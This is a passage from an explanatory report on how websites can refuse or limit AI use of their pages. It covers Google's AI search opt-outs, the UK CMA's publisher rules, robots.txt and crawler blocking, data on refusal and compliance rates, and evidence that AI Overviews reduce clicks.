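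Courts could also decide that the answer depends on how the developer obtained the copy. Alsup's holding was close to this, and Szpunar's conditions for lawful access support a similar approach. Companies would pay for past piracy and for getting round paywalls, then switch to lawful copies. Operators of open sites would earn nothing from such a rule unless a refusal in robots.txt made later copying unlawful. A refusal can have that effect in the EU, but its legal effect is much less certain in the US, where an operator who wanted to be paid might have to put pages behind a login.

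If the legal test is whether a model displaces the sites it was trained on, payment would go to operators who can prove that AI products took their readers or customers. A court might then treat a recipe site more generously than a literary magazine, because an AI answer is a better substitute for a recipe. A gardener who runs a small site could have a sound claim that would cost far more to prove than it would bring in. Small sites would therefore need class actions, which a judge would allow only if their losses were similar enough to try together.

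## Can a site refuse AI use without losing its search traffic?

Since 31 August 2026, website operators anywhere have been able to keep their pages out of Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode without leaving its ordinary search results. They lose any visits those AI features were sending them. Google developed the control while the CMA was preparing to require one. Many publishers still hadn't tried it in November, because they couldn't see how many visits they might lose.

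### What each Google control stops

The bluntest way to refuse is to block Googlebot in robots.txt. Google then can't fetch new versions of the pages for any purpose, including ordinary search. It may still list a blocked page's address if other sites link to the page, usually without a description. To remove pages from Google Search completely, an operator has to put a "noindex" tag on them and let Googlebot crawl them so it can read the tag.

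A milder option is to limit the extract that Google shows with a search result, using the nosnippet tag to remove it or max-snippet to shorten it. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* (January 2026) confirmed that these controls also apply to AI Overviews. But nosnippet removes the ordinary extract too, as the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) pointed out. A gardener who used it would still have a link to the pruning page in search results, but without an extract to tell searchers what the page covered.

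Google-Extended, a robots.txt entry for refusing some AI uses, doesn't affect a site's ordinary search listing. It covers the training of Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, but doesn't keep a page out of AI Overviews. In 2025 it also didn't stop Google's search division from training on refused pages, as Eli Collins of Google DeepMind testified. Google now tells operators, in its help page *Search generative AI control*, to use Google-Extended to limit the training of the models that write AI search answers. This appears to close the gap Collins described, at least for pages Google hasn't already used to train those models.

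Google began testing the newest control, a Search Console setting, with some UK website owners on 3 June 2026. It covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles. Sites are included by default. If an operator excludes a site, Google stops linking to it in these features and stops using its content to ground their answers, generally within a few days. The setting does not affect training, and 9to5Google noted that it does not cover the Gemini app.

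| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open | Effect on ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | New copying by Google's search crawler | Use of copies that Google already holds or gets elsewhere | The site risks losing its listings |
| Snippet limits | Use of the restricted text in extracts and AI Overviews | Training | Shorter extracts, or none |
| Google-Extended | Future training of Gemini and search AI models; grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI | Grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode | None |
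| Search Console control | Links and grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI Overviews in Discover | Training; the Gemini app | None, according to Google |

An operator who wants to refuse both training and AI answers needs to change settings in two places. Changing only the Search Console setting leaves the site open to training, while a site that adds only Google-Extended can still appear in an AI Overview. Neither mistake would be obvious from the site or its ordinary search results.

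Even with both settings in place, Google keeps the right to use a site's content "to power Google Search as a whole", for instance to help its systems interpret the language of queries and web pages. Google told the CMA that it also uses the models behind its AI search features for other search tasks, such as ranking. Opting out keeps a page out of AI answers, but Google may still use a language model to rank it. Most operators probably wouldn't object to that, since they want Google to understand their pages well enough to list them.

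Operators can register a folder in Search Console, such as a newspaper's recipe section, and give it a different setting from the rest of the site. A folder without its own setting follows the nearest level above it that has one. For example, if a charity opts out its domain, a volunteer's blog on that domain may be opted out too, but the volunteer can change this by registering the blog separately.

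News sites that opt out may also lose their place in the Top Stories box that can appear inside an AI Overview. The box is a row of news headlines, and many publishers wouldn't think of it as an AI feature. John Shehata, who runs the search-tracking company NewzDash, thinks the opt-out "will likely remove publishers from Top Stories inside AI Overviews", as quoted in Search Engine Journal. Google hasn't confirmed this.

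### The UK's Publisher Conduct Requirement

On 10 October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in general search. The designation lets the CMA set rules for Google's future conduct without first proving that Google broke competition law. The CMA proposed rules on publishers' content on 28 January 2026, and Google said the same day that it was exploring an opt-out specifically for AI features in search. The CMA imposed the final Publisher Conduct Requirement on 3 June, the day Google began testing the opt-out.

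Regulation, or the prospect of it, very probably led to that control. Google had offered Google-Extended since 2023, but when it launched AI Overviews in 2024, sites could not use Google-Extended to opt out of them.

The CMA requires Google to let operators withhold their pages from training (including fine-tuning) and grounding, both in search and in other products such as the Gemini app. It also barred Google from getting around a refusal by paying another company to crawl the site.

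Google also must not penalise a site for refusing. It can't use the refusal as a ranking signal or display the site's pages differently in ordinary results. The CMA added a ban on retaliation outside the UK, because publishers might fear that Google would lower their rankings in other countries.

A publisher would find it hard to prove a breach of this ban. Google changes its ranking systems often, so a newspaper that opted out in January and lost a tenth of its search visits in February couldn't tell from its own figures whether Google had punished it. The CMA can demand Google's internal records, which makes the ban more credible than a promise from Google alone.

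The rules protect sites in any country, but only for AI output that Google shows to users in the UK. The CMA wanted all sites competing for British readers to have the same choice. If only British recipe sites could leave AI Overviews, for example, an American competitor would have to stay in and might gain the visits they lost. Google released the control worldwide, which the UK rules don't require. Outside the UK, Google could change or withdraw the control unless another country's law prevented it.

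Google must also take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to open them. Many publishers asked for "prominent" credit or a minimum standard. The CMA instead lets Google take account of user experience, "design aesthetics and source diversity". It also dropped a reference to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer, after Google warned that it might have to display dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources.

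That leaves Google a lot of discretion. A small link icon at the end of a paragraph might satisfy the rule or breach it, depending on how the CMA weighs the design against the publisher's interest in visitors. The CMA also decided against a special complaints process for misattributed content, because Google might have to handle complaints from a large share of the sites in its index. But it expects Google to explain how publishers can flag inaccurate or missing credit, according to *The publisher conduct requirement*, the CMA's one-page summary of the rules.

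### What publishers should be able to measure

Google has to tell each publisher how often its links appeared in AI search features, how often users clicked them, and the resulting click-through rate. It must report these figures separately from those for Google Search as a whole. Many publishers also wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google told the CMA that users move between the two features and that splitting the figures would make them volatile and hard to compare over time. The CMA accepted combined figures.

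Figures that combine AI Overviews and AI Mode could hide a large difference between them. Suppose that AI Overviews show a magazine's link 90,000 times and bring 1,800 clicks, while AI Mode shows it 10,000 times and brings 20. The magazine would see a click-through rate of 1.8%, without knowing that the rate was 2% in AI Overviews and 0.2% in AI Mode. If a single opt-out covered both features, the lack of separate figures would matter less to the immediate decision, but it would weaken the magazine's case for a separate opt-out from AI Mode.

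The CMA also requires Google to label visits that come from AI search features. A newspaper can then use its own records to see whether those visitors stayed, subscribed or left after a few seconds. The CMA rejected Google's argument that publishers already had the tools to judge this. It preferred labelled visits to a quality score from Google because publishers would trust their own assessments more.

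Most of the requirement took effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding in search. Google told the CMA that page-level choices would mean crawling pages repeatedly, at a cost to both sides. The CMA saw no evidence of this and noted that Google already offers similar choices in other contexts.

Google must report to the CMA on its compliance every six months for the first year, and annually after that if the CMA is broadly satisfied. Several publishers and trade groups wanted an independent audit at the start. The CMA decided that Google's implementation plan and regular reports made this unnecessary, though it can still commission an expert report if it has concerns. If Google breaks the rules, the CMA can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

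### What Google can still use

An opt-out doesn't affect models that Google has already trained, so only new articles get its full benefit. It is therefore more useful to a daily newspaper than to the owner of a finished archive.

Google may also continue to use open-source datasets, even those containing pages that site owners have withheld. A site owner could block Google-Extended in robots.txt, and Google could still train on a copy of the site in a free archive. Many publishers told the CMA that this would let Google ignore their choices, and some pointed out that the legality of certain datasets is unclear or disputed.

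The CMA replied that anyone can use open datasets, whereas its rules deal with pages that Google collects by crawling. That makes sense for a competition regulator, since Google gains no advantage over its rivals from an archive they can all download. It is much less satisfactory for the gardener, who didn't want Google to train on the site at all. The gardener could also block the archives' crawlers, but that wouldn't recall copies others have already downloaded.

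The search AI features share one opt-out, so a publisher has to leave all of them or none. Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association said the lack of separate choices was still a concern (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). David Buttle, founder of the publishers' coalition SPUR, argued that it could deter publishers from opting out, particularly because the opt-out also covers AI summaries in Discover. A magazine that gets most of its readers from Discover might accept AI Mode rather than risk that traffic.

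Google doesn't have to pay anyone under the requirement, though the CMA has kept open the option of setting rules on fair terms. The CMA will also monitor the growth of AI agents, which carry out tasks for users and could change how Google uses publishers' pages.

### Why publishers were waiting in autumn 2026

Between June and the end of November, Google gave operators figures on how often their pages appeared in AI search features, but none on clicks. *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) listed the available data as impressions, pages, countries, devices and dates. A publisher could see that AI Overviews had shown its links a million times, but not whether 500 or 50,000 readers had clicked on them.

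Abu-Fadel quotes Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, the owner of Trusted Reviews, as saying, "Everyone is holding off." Publishers didn't want to switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it produced. Dicker expected the data to arrive shortly before Black Friday, when product-review sites have the most to lose from an experiment.

Other publishers had their own reasons. Carly Steven, who directs ecommerce and commercial editorial at the Daily Mail, said it still mattered to be "on the surfaces where users are". Josh Muncke's team at The Economist Group hadn't tested the controls and wanted to make "more structured, data-driven calls". These are only a few people at professional publishers, so "everyone" is surely an exaggeration. Google has to give the CMA data on publishers' use of each control, which would measure take-up far better.

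A publisher might stay in AI Overviews because it gets valuable visits from them, because it fears losing the few visits it has left, or because it has never heard of the opt-out control. Low take-up therefore wouldn't show that publishers were content with the exchange. The CMA plans to compare use of the controls across types of publisher and look for barriers, but to tell these reasons apart, it would also need to ask publishers that stayed in why they did so.

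Google has also made staying in its AI features more attractive by making links more prominent and adding carousels of timely articles. Buttle thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough visitors that they let it use their content voluntarily, without other compensation. If so, the threat of opting out is already getting publishers better links, but not money. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes the changes as a way to help people find websites and to strengthen those sites' audiences.

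*Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reported that a site opted out to estimate how many clicks it had been getting from AI Overviews and AI Mode. The estimate was about a fifth of its clicks, though clicks on its ordinary listings may have risen after it left. A single site's visits can change for many other reasons, such as the season or an update to Google's rankings, but a share of that size would explain why publishers hesitated to opt out.

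A publisher could run a more reliable test by opting out one folder and keeping a similar one in. A recipe site might opt out half its soup recipes for six weeks, compare them with the other half, and then swap the two halves. The swap would make cold weather or a food trend less likely to distort the result. Until page-level controls arrive, the site would first have to sort the recipes into separate folders, and changing their addresses could itself affect their rankings.

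### The click data arrived in December

*Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google still had nothing to announce on 2 November about adding more AI search data. *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026), a post on Google's blog, announced new Search Console data for AI features on 1 December, two days before the UK deadline and four days after Black Friday. According to *New Google Search Console Generative Al Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026), sites worldwide began to receive data on clicks and click-through rates as well as impressions. Google also groups the searches that led to a site by topic, but withholds individual searches to protect users' privacy.

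Google now also labels visits from AI Overviews and AI Mode in the UK by adding a tag to the web address when a user clicks a link. Southern (2026), in *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links*, found that the tag stays in the address when a reader sends it to a friend, so the friend's visit can look like another click from Google. Publishers can correct for this by also checking the referrer, the page the visitor came from.

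With the new figures, Google claimed that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI search features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall, which means the other half don't. AI Overviews may also reduce clicks on the ordinary results below them, which would lower the overall rate and make the AI features look better by comparison. A site could therefore have a higher click-through rate in AI features but get fewer visits in total.

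The content consultant Steve Wilson-Beales checked the figures for a number of sites on the day they came out. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions in search rose on every site, but click-through rates fell on most (Wilson-Beales, 2026, *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*). On most of the sites, the click-through rate was lower in AI features than in search overall. The gap between impressions and clicks was wider in Discover. Wilson-Beales acknowledged that the sites weren't a representative sample, so his findings can't disprove Google's claim about the web as a whole.

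Publishers can now see how many clicks an opt-out would put at risk, but they have to opt out to learn how many they would lose. Suppose a site gets 10,000 clicks a month from Google, and the new reports show that 2,000 of them come from AI features. If the site opts out and 500 of those readers find it through ordinary results instead, it loses 1,500 clicks, or 15% of its Google traffic.

They also leave some uncertainty about the 2,000. Wilson-Beales pointed out that Google's help pages don't explain whether a click on a Top Stories headline inside an AI Overview counts as a click on an AI feature. For a news site, such clicks could make up much of the total. Google also doesn't yet let other companies' software collect the figures from Search Console, so publishers have to read or export them by hand. A newspaper with an analytics team can manage this, but a publisher that runs dozens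 of small sites with two staff may not have time.

### The dispute over separate crawlers

Many publishers asked the CMA for a different remedy, crawler separation, under which Google would use one crawler for search and another for generative AI. Operators could then allow the search crawler and block the AI crawler. They can already do this with OpenAI, and the Association of Online Publishers told the CMA that OpenAI's and Microsoft's use of several crawlers showed that separation was practical. But Microsoft said that requiring Google to separate its crawlers would be disproportionate.

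The main practical difference between the Search Console control and separate crawlers is who enforces the refusal. With the Search Console control, Google copies the page for search and promises not to use the copy in AI features. With separate crawlers, the site's operator could block the AI crawler on the server and see each attempt in the logs. Several publishers, including the BBC and the Guardian's owner, told the CMA that they wouldn't be confident Google was respecting their choices if Google ran the controls.

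The CMA replied that separate crawlers wouldn't settle this either. Google would still hold a copy of the page for search and could pass it to its AI teams, so someone would still have to monitor Google's systems. This is a strong argument about compliance, because a site can't stay in Google Search without giving Google a copy. The site must then rely on Google, or on a regulator with access to Google's records, to limit how that copy is used.

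Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and sells tools to block or charge crawlers, also favoured separation. It told the CMA that Google's controls would be more complex and give publishers less useful data. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in separation, because its customers can't use its tools against a combined Google crawler without risking their place in search. But both Cloudflare and the European Publishers Council accepted that well-designed controls could still help publishers.

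The CMA wanted publishers to be able to make an informed choice about whether to deal with Google, and thought the extra data unnecessary for that. The data would be more useful to a publisher negotiating a price. Logs from a separate AI crawler would show which articles Google fetched for AI and how often, but not how much an article had contributed to a model.

Google called crawler separation an "extreme structural remedy" and said it would be costly and disrupt search for users. Publishers were sceptical of Google's cost estimates because it already runs several crawlers. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group added that a second crawler wouldn't put much extra load on their servers.

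The CMA considered Google's other crawlers a poor guide to the cost of a second crawler, because they operate on a much smaller scale. It cited figures showing that in May 2025 Googlebot made about 50% of all web crawls, Googlebot-Image 3.3% and the rest of Google's crawlers 4.3%. It also argued that a small cost to each site would add up to a large one. For example, if a second crawler cost each of 100 million sites 50p a year, the total would be £50 million a year.

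The CMA concluded that separation and improved controls would be about equally effective, and chose controls because they were cheaper and therefore more proportionate. It relied partly on Google's own cost estimates, which publishers have good reason to distrust, but it also did a rough check of its own and found that crawling the web twice might alone make separation more expensive.

Google might be able to give publishers much of what they wanted without crawling the web twice. Google-Extended has no crawler of its own. It is a name that Google looks for in robots.txt when deciding how to use pages its ordinary crawlers have fetched. A similar name for AI Overviews and AI Mode would let publishers state their choice in a public file that software could write and outsiders could read, instead of in a private Google dashboard. It wouldn't let a server block Google's AI crawling separately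 or show how often Google used a page.

Several publishers asked for controls they could automate and use with other companies' tools. Google told the CMA that requiring this for page-level choices would be disproportionate, and warned that the industry might settle on a different standard. The CMA required page-level controls to be "effective and efficient" without specifying a format, and will consider changing the rule if a common standard emerges. The controls Google builds by March will therefore matter a great deal to large publishers, because a newspaper with two million articles can't set them one article at a time.

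### Action in the EU, the US and Japan

On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google had abused a dominant position by using online content for AI. It set out to establish how far Google built AI Overviews and AI Mode on content from publishers who were not appropriately paid and could not refuse without losing access to search. It also set out to examine YouTube, which requires creators to let Google use their uploads for purposes that include AI training but bars rival developers from training on them.

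The Commission has no legal deadline for a decision. When the CMA published its rules in June 2026, it listed the investigation among the foreign developments it would follow. The Commission's July 2026 fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, came from a different case.

Google's worldwide opt-out weakens the complaint that publishers can't refuse AI use, at least for the period after August 2026. It doesn't address payment or the earlier period, when AI Overviews ran in Europe without such a control. If the Commission finds that Google broke the law, it can fine the company and order changes. Publishers wouldn't receive the fine, but they could rely on the decision when suing for damages in national courts, where they would then mainly have to prove their losses.

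Publishers' groups in Germany and Italy have also complained about AI Overviews to their national regulators under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on the duties of online platforms. They argue that the summaries reduce visits to news sites and threaten media diversity. This argument treats lost traffic as a harm to public debate, so newspapers could make it more easily than a gardening site could.

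In the US search case, the Justice Department and a group of states asked Judge Amit Mehta to make Google let publishers opt out of AI training and fine-tuning, and to forbid it from retaliating against those who did. Mehta refused in September 2025 because the case was about Google's distribution contracts. American operators can use the worldwide control, but the ruling doesn't protect them if Google changes it. For that, they would need a new law or to win a lawsuit like the one Penske Media has brought.

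Japanese media reported in December 2025 that the Japan Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition authority, was preparing a survey of how AI search services use news articles. The survey would reportedly cover companies including Google, Microsoft and LY Corporation, which runs Yahoo Japan. The commission can't use such a survey to order a company to do anything, but the survey can lead to guidance or a formal case.

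Japanese law also prohibits the abuse of a "superior bargaining position", a rule that fits this dispute unusually well because a company can hold such a position over a particular business partner without dominating a whole market. In a 2023 report on news distribution, the authority had already warned that platforms could break this rule by setting unreasonably low fees for articles. A publisher relying on the rule would have to show that it couldn't realistically stop dealing with the search company. A record of how its traffic changed when it tried to opt out could help show this.

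## Do AI crawlers obey a site's refusal?

Most leading AI companies other than Google use separate crawlers for search and training, so a website operator can admit one and refuse the other. Some bots obey such a refusal, but several companies exempt bots that fetch pages to answer a user's question. Even if every bot obeyed, a page could still reach a training set through an archive, a copy on another site or an old crawl, and a developer has little reason to pay for a page it can get another way.

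### Refusing one crawler and admitting another

The gardener could admit OpenAI's search crawler and refuse its training crawler with four lines in robots.txt:

```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Each group in a robots.txt file names a crawler and lists the paths it may or may not fetch. "Disallow: /" covers the whole site, while "Disallow: /pruning/" covers only that folder. OpenAI uses OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search answers and GPTBot to collect training text. If a site allows both crawlers, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes, according to PPC Land.

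A crawler that a site's robots.txt file doesn't name may fetch everything, unless the operator adds a group for all other crawlers, marked with an asterisk. Blocking that group would also turn away any search engine the operator forgot to list. The operator therefore has to know the AI crawlers by name and keep up with new ones.

The Allow and Disallow lines cover only fetching. A site owner can't use them to set a price, or to tell a company to index a page but not train on it. The gardener's four lines work only because OpenAI has given each crawler name its own purpose.

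### The search for a common signal

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has worked on this problem for nearly two years. Its AI Preferences group, AIPREF, wants operators to be able to state how companies may use a page after fetching it. In October 2026 the group's draft distinguished between AI training, AI answers and search, according to AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026). An operator could refuse training by adding one line to robots.txt.

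The IETF's aipref group has had trouble agreeing on what its terms mean. In 2025 its draft failed a "last call", the final check for agreement within the group, and a meeting summary on the group's site described it as "back to square one". The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page shows that the group then moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026. It missed both deadlines. The April 2026 draft (Keller and Thomson, 2026) carried a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus.

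In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a simpler proposal, a training opt-out written by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* keeps the robots.txt format but lets the first line of a group name a purpose instead of a crawler. The gardener could then refuse training by all four companies at once, without knowing their crawlers' names.

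Kelley's proposal is an individual draft, not an IETF standard, so other developers can ignore it. A month after the announcements, AIPREF's co-chair Mark Nottingham wrote to the group about *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*. Competing companies that agree on how to treat their suppliers' refusals need to be careful about competition law.

Two participants asked how private agreements override general signals, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). A newspaper would need such an override to publish a general refusal and still sell access to one company. Others object to the AIPREF project itself. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defends automated access because it powers tools for finding, preserving and analysing online information. A signal limited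 to training would harm these tools less than one covering all automated use.

### Blocking a crawler at the server

A preference signal works only if the crawler cooperates, but a server can refuse to send the page. Each request arrives with the crawler's stated name and internet address. The server, or a firewall in front of it, checks these against a list and returns an error instead of the text to crawlers it blocks. Checking the address also reveals crawlers that falsely use a well-known crawler's name.

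Operators have been using such blocks more. In November 2026, servers answered 13.0% of AI bots' requests with "403 Forbidden", up from 5.9% in January, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), based on Cloudflare data. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now block all AI bots except those they have approved. With an approved list, a publisher doesn't have to learn the name of each new crawler.

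The gardener can get similar protection without a technical team. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than 20% of the web, lets even non-paying customers separately block bots used for search, for training, or as "agents" that act for a user in real time. Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that, for domains joining from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare would block training and agent bots by default on pages with adverts.

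Cloudflare also announced a riskier change for the same date. It would apply the stricter of a customer's two settings to any crawler that combines search and training. Customers who had chosen to block training would then block Googlebot as well, unless they opted out of the change, and could lose their Google traffic even if they only wanted to refuse training. Cloudflare wants to pressure Google into splitting its crawler, but the change would harm Cloudflare's own customers first.

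Servers also cannot reliably block bots that imitate human readers. Stricter checks catch more bots but inconvenience more readers.

### How many sites refuse

The first large wave of refusals came in 2023 and 2024. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined the websites behind widely used training datasets. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts that, in the year to April 2024, AI crawler restrictions grew from covering almost none of the text in those datasets to covering more than 5% of it, and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Later research on popular sites found that restrictions grew more slowly after this first wave, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026).

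Recent counts vary widely depending on which sites are checked. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November and could read robots.txt on 6,368 of them. Of those, 16.8% refused OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, but only 6.7% refused its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, so many operators distinguish between the two uses. AnswerIndex first reported 25.2% for GPTBot because it counted sites whose servers denied access to robots.txt as refusing every crawler. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may treat such a site as having no restrictions.

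SEOmator reported that Cloudflare's tracking service, Radar, found 12.8% of 4,261 files refusing GPTBot on 5 October and 21.5% of 4,468 on 30 November. A change in the sample, or in one large web platform's default settings, would explain the jump more easily than about 400 operators deciding separately.

In the most thorough count, *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3,445,751 Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites, both ordinary and popular, in October 2026. The share refusing AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In every country, sites on a list of the web's most popular domains were at least 3.6 times as likely to refuse as the rest.

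Lawenda also traced who wrote each refusal. In the Czech Republic, 78% of refusals came from the default settings of companies that host or build websites, and nearly all of those came from the online shop platform Shoptet. Shoptet's template allows search and refuses training unless the shop's owner changes it. Without that template, the Czech refusal rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

Settings that refuse AI training by default remained active on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, but when owners had to switch the refusal on, at most 2.1% did. This is strong evidence for publishers' argument that the default decides the outcome for most sites. It doesn't show what owners want, since an owner may not know about the setting or may be happy to appear in AI products. It also doesn't settle whether a platform's default legally counts as the owner's own refusal.

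### Which bots comply

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested four versions of robots.txt and used 40 days of server logs from 36 websites to see how 130 bots that identified themselves responded. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

Because the researchers controlled the instructions, they could compare them with each bot's requests. But the sites belonged to one institution, and the logs date from 2025 or earlier. Companies have since changed their bots and policies. The researchers also couldn't identify who ran the visitors that gave no name.

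More recent figures come from TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers and sells AI companies access to the publishers' pages. In the last quarter of 2024, 3.3% of AI bots' requests went to pages that robots.txt barred them from visiting. The share reached 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025, according to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), and 30% in the fourth quarter, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*.

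Part of that rise could have happened without any bot behaving worse. Suppose a bot ignores robots.txt completely and spreads its requests evenly over 100 sites. If the number of sites that refuse it rises from three to 30, the share of its requests that break the rules rises from 3% to 30%, although the bot hasn't changed. A better measure would compare the same bot's requests to the same sites before and after they refuse it.

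Much of the disobedience comes from page fetchers, which load a page when someone asks a chatbot a question. In the last quarter of 2025, 42% of requests by OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, went to sites that had refused it by name. OpenAI now says robots.txt may not apply to this bot because a user started the request. But it did not remove the language about compliance from its documentation until 9 December, so for most of that quarter operators had reason to expect the bot to obey.

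Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, exempts its user-triggered fetcher from robots.txt, and Google says its own user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey it, including the one that fetches pages for users. The case for an exemption is that the fetcher acts like the user's browser, which doesn't check robots.txt either. But a person using a browser sees the site's page, with its adverts and other articles, while a chatbot user may see only a few sentences drawn from it.

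TollBit's report on the first half of 2026 covered 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. About 15% of the page fetchers it identified reached pages that European sites had closed to them, PPC Land reported. This is a share of fetchers, whereas the earlier 30% was a share of requests by all kinds of AI bot, so the lower figure doesn't show an improvement. A fetcher that few sites have refused will also have a clean record because it had few rules to break.

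TollBit and Cloudflare both sell services to publishers who worry about bots. Neither company sees the whole web, and their data sometimes show opposite trends. TollBit found that training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear reported that training's share of the crawler requests Cloudflare could classify rose from 22% in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026.

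Both may be right, because the periods overlap only partly and a share can rise while the total falls. TollBit also found that AI bots scraped the median European site four times as often as the median North American one, but Cloudflare and the security company DataDome saw no such consistent gap, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. TollBit's result may partly reflect the kinds of publisher that use its service. These figures are safer as evidence that disobedience is common than as a measure of how common it is across the web.

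### How refused pages still reach developers

Even if GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, obeys the gardener's four lines, copies of the site remain available elsewhere. One source is the Common Crawl archive. Its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, but many operators who refuse AI crawlers don't name CCBot. In the five countries Lawenda studied, only 18% to 53% of the sites that refused crawlers by name also refused CCBot. Between 20% and 42% named only one company's crawlers, which left their pages open to all other companies' crawlers.

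Refusing CCBot also withholds pages from the researchers and archivists who use Common Crawl. A developer could solve much of the problem without asking operators to do anything more. Common Crawl keeps copies of robots.txt files, which Lawenda used to work out when Shoptet changed its template. A developer could check the file that was in force when Common Crawl copied a page, and leave the page out if the site had refused the developer's own crawler.

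Copies on other sites are harder to deal with, because a robots.txt file applies only to the site that hosts it. A newspaper may supply an article to a partner that accepts AI crawlers, or a forum user may paste in the gardener's whole pruning guide. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, but that could leave the forum's copy in the dataset. To honour the gardener's refusal, they would have to work out which site published the text first.

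A site's refusal also doesn't remove copies made in earlier crawls. Common Crawl was collecting European pages in 2009, so its archive may hold years of copies of a site that first refuses in 2026. A start-up founded in 2027 could train on them without sending a crawler to the site. For a reference site whose pages seldom change, the old copies may be nearly as useful as new ones.

Developers can also buy text or search results from companies whose crawlers the operator has never heard of. The CMA bans only Google from paying others to crawl a site that has refused. Operators who want to charge for training therefore need a refusal that still applies when one company passes the text to another, which robots.txt was not designed to provide.

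### Checking what went into a model

When a developer publishes its training dataset, as the Allen Institute does for Olmo, outsiders can search it for a site's address or a distinctive sentence from the site. Finding a page in Common Crawl is much weaker evidence that a model was trained on it, because the developer may have filtered the page out.

The gardener could test a closed model by switching off its web search and asking it to continue a passage from the site. If the model produced the next hundred words exactly, the text was almost certainly in its training data, though perhaps from someone else's copy. If it failed, the gardener would learn very little, because models tend not to retain text that appeared only once or twice in their training data.

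For a cleaner test, the gardener could invent an apple variety and describe it on a new page that refused every crawler from the day it went online. If a model later described the apple without searching the web, that would show the page had reached its training data despite the refusal. But the developer might have used the page even if the model knew nothing about the apple.

Courts and regulators can see internal records, such as the Google planning draft that emerged in the US search case, but an operator without a lawsuit or a regulator's help has to rely on what the developer says.

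Disclosure rules help a little. The EU's template for training summaries asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and their own crawlers, and to say when those crawlers collected data. If a summary lists Common Crawl, the gardener can search that archive for the site to see whether the developer could have had a copy. But the gardener can't tell from the summary whether the developer filtered that copy out.

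A more useful rule would let operators enter their domain and see how many of its pages each model was trained on, and when the developer collected them. Developers that record the source of every document could build this lookup fairly easily, though it would miss copies on other people's sites. An independent auditor would have to check the answers against the training data, because operators couldn't tell whether a reported zero was true.

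## Do AI answers cost websites visits and income?

Publishers ask for compensation mainly because they believe AI answers reduce visits to their sites, and the strongest evidence so far supports that belief. In a randomised experiment in early 2026, Google's AI Overviews reduced clicks to other websites by 38% on the searches where they appeared, and by about 19% across all searches. It is much less clear how much of that loss comes from training on websites' pages and how much from retrieving them for an answer.

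### An experiment with AI Overviews

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 participants. For another 374, it removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode.

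The extension recorded when Google was about to show an overview, even if it then hid it. The researchers could therefore compare the same kinds of search with and without one:

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clicks per search, where Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, where it produced none | 0.63 | 0.66 |
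| Share of those searches with no click | 50% | 47% |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

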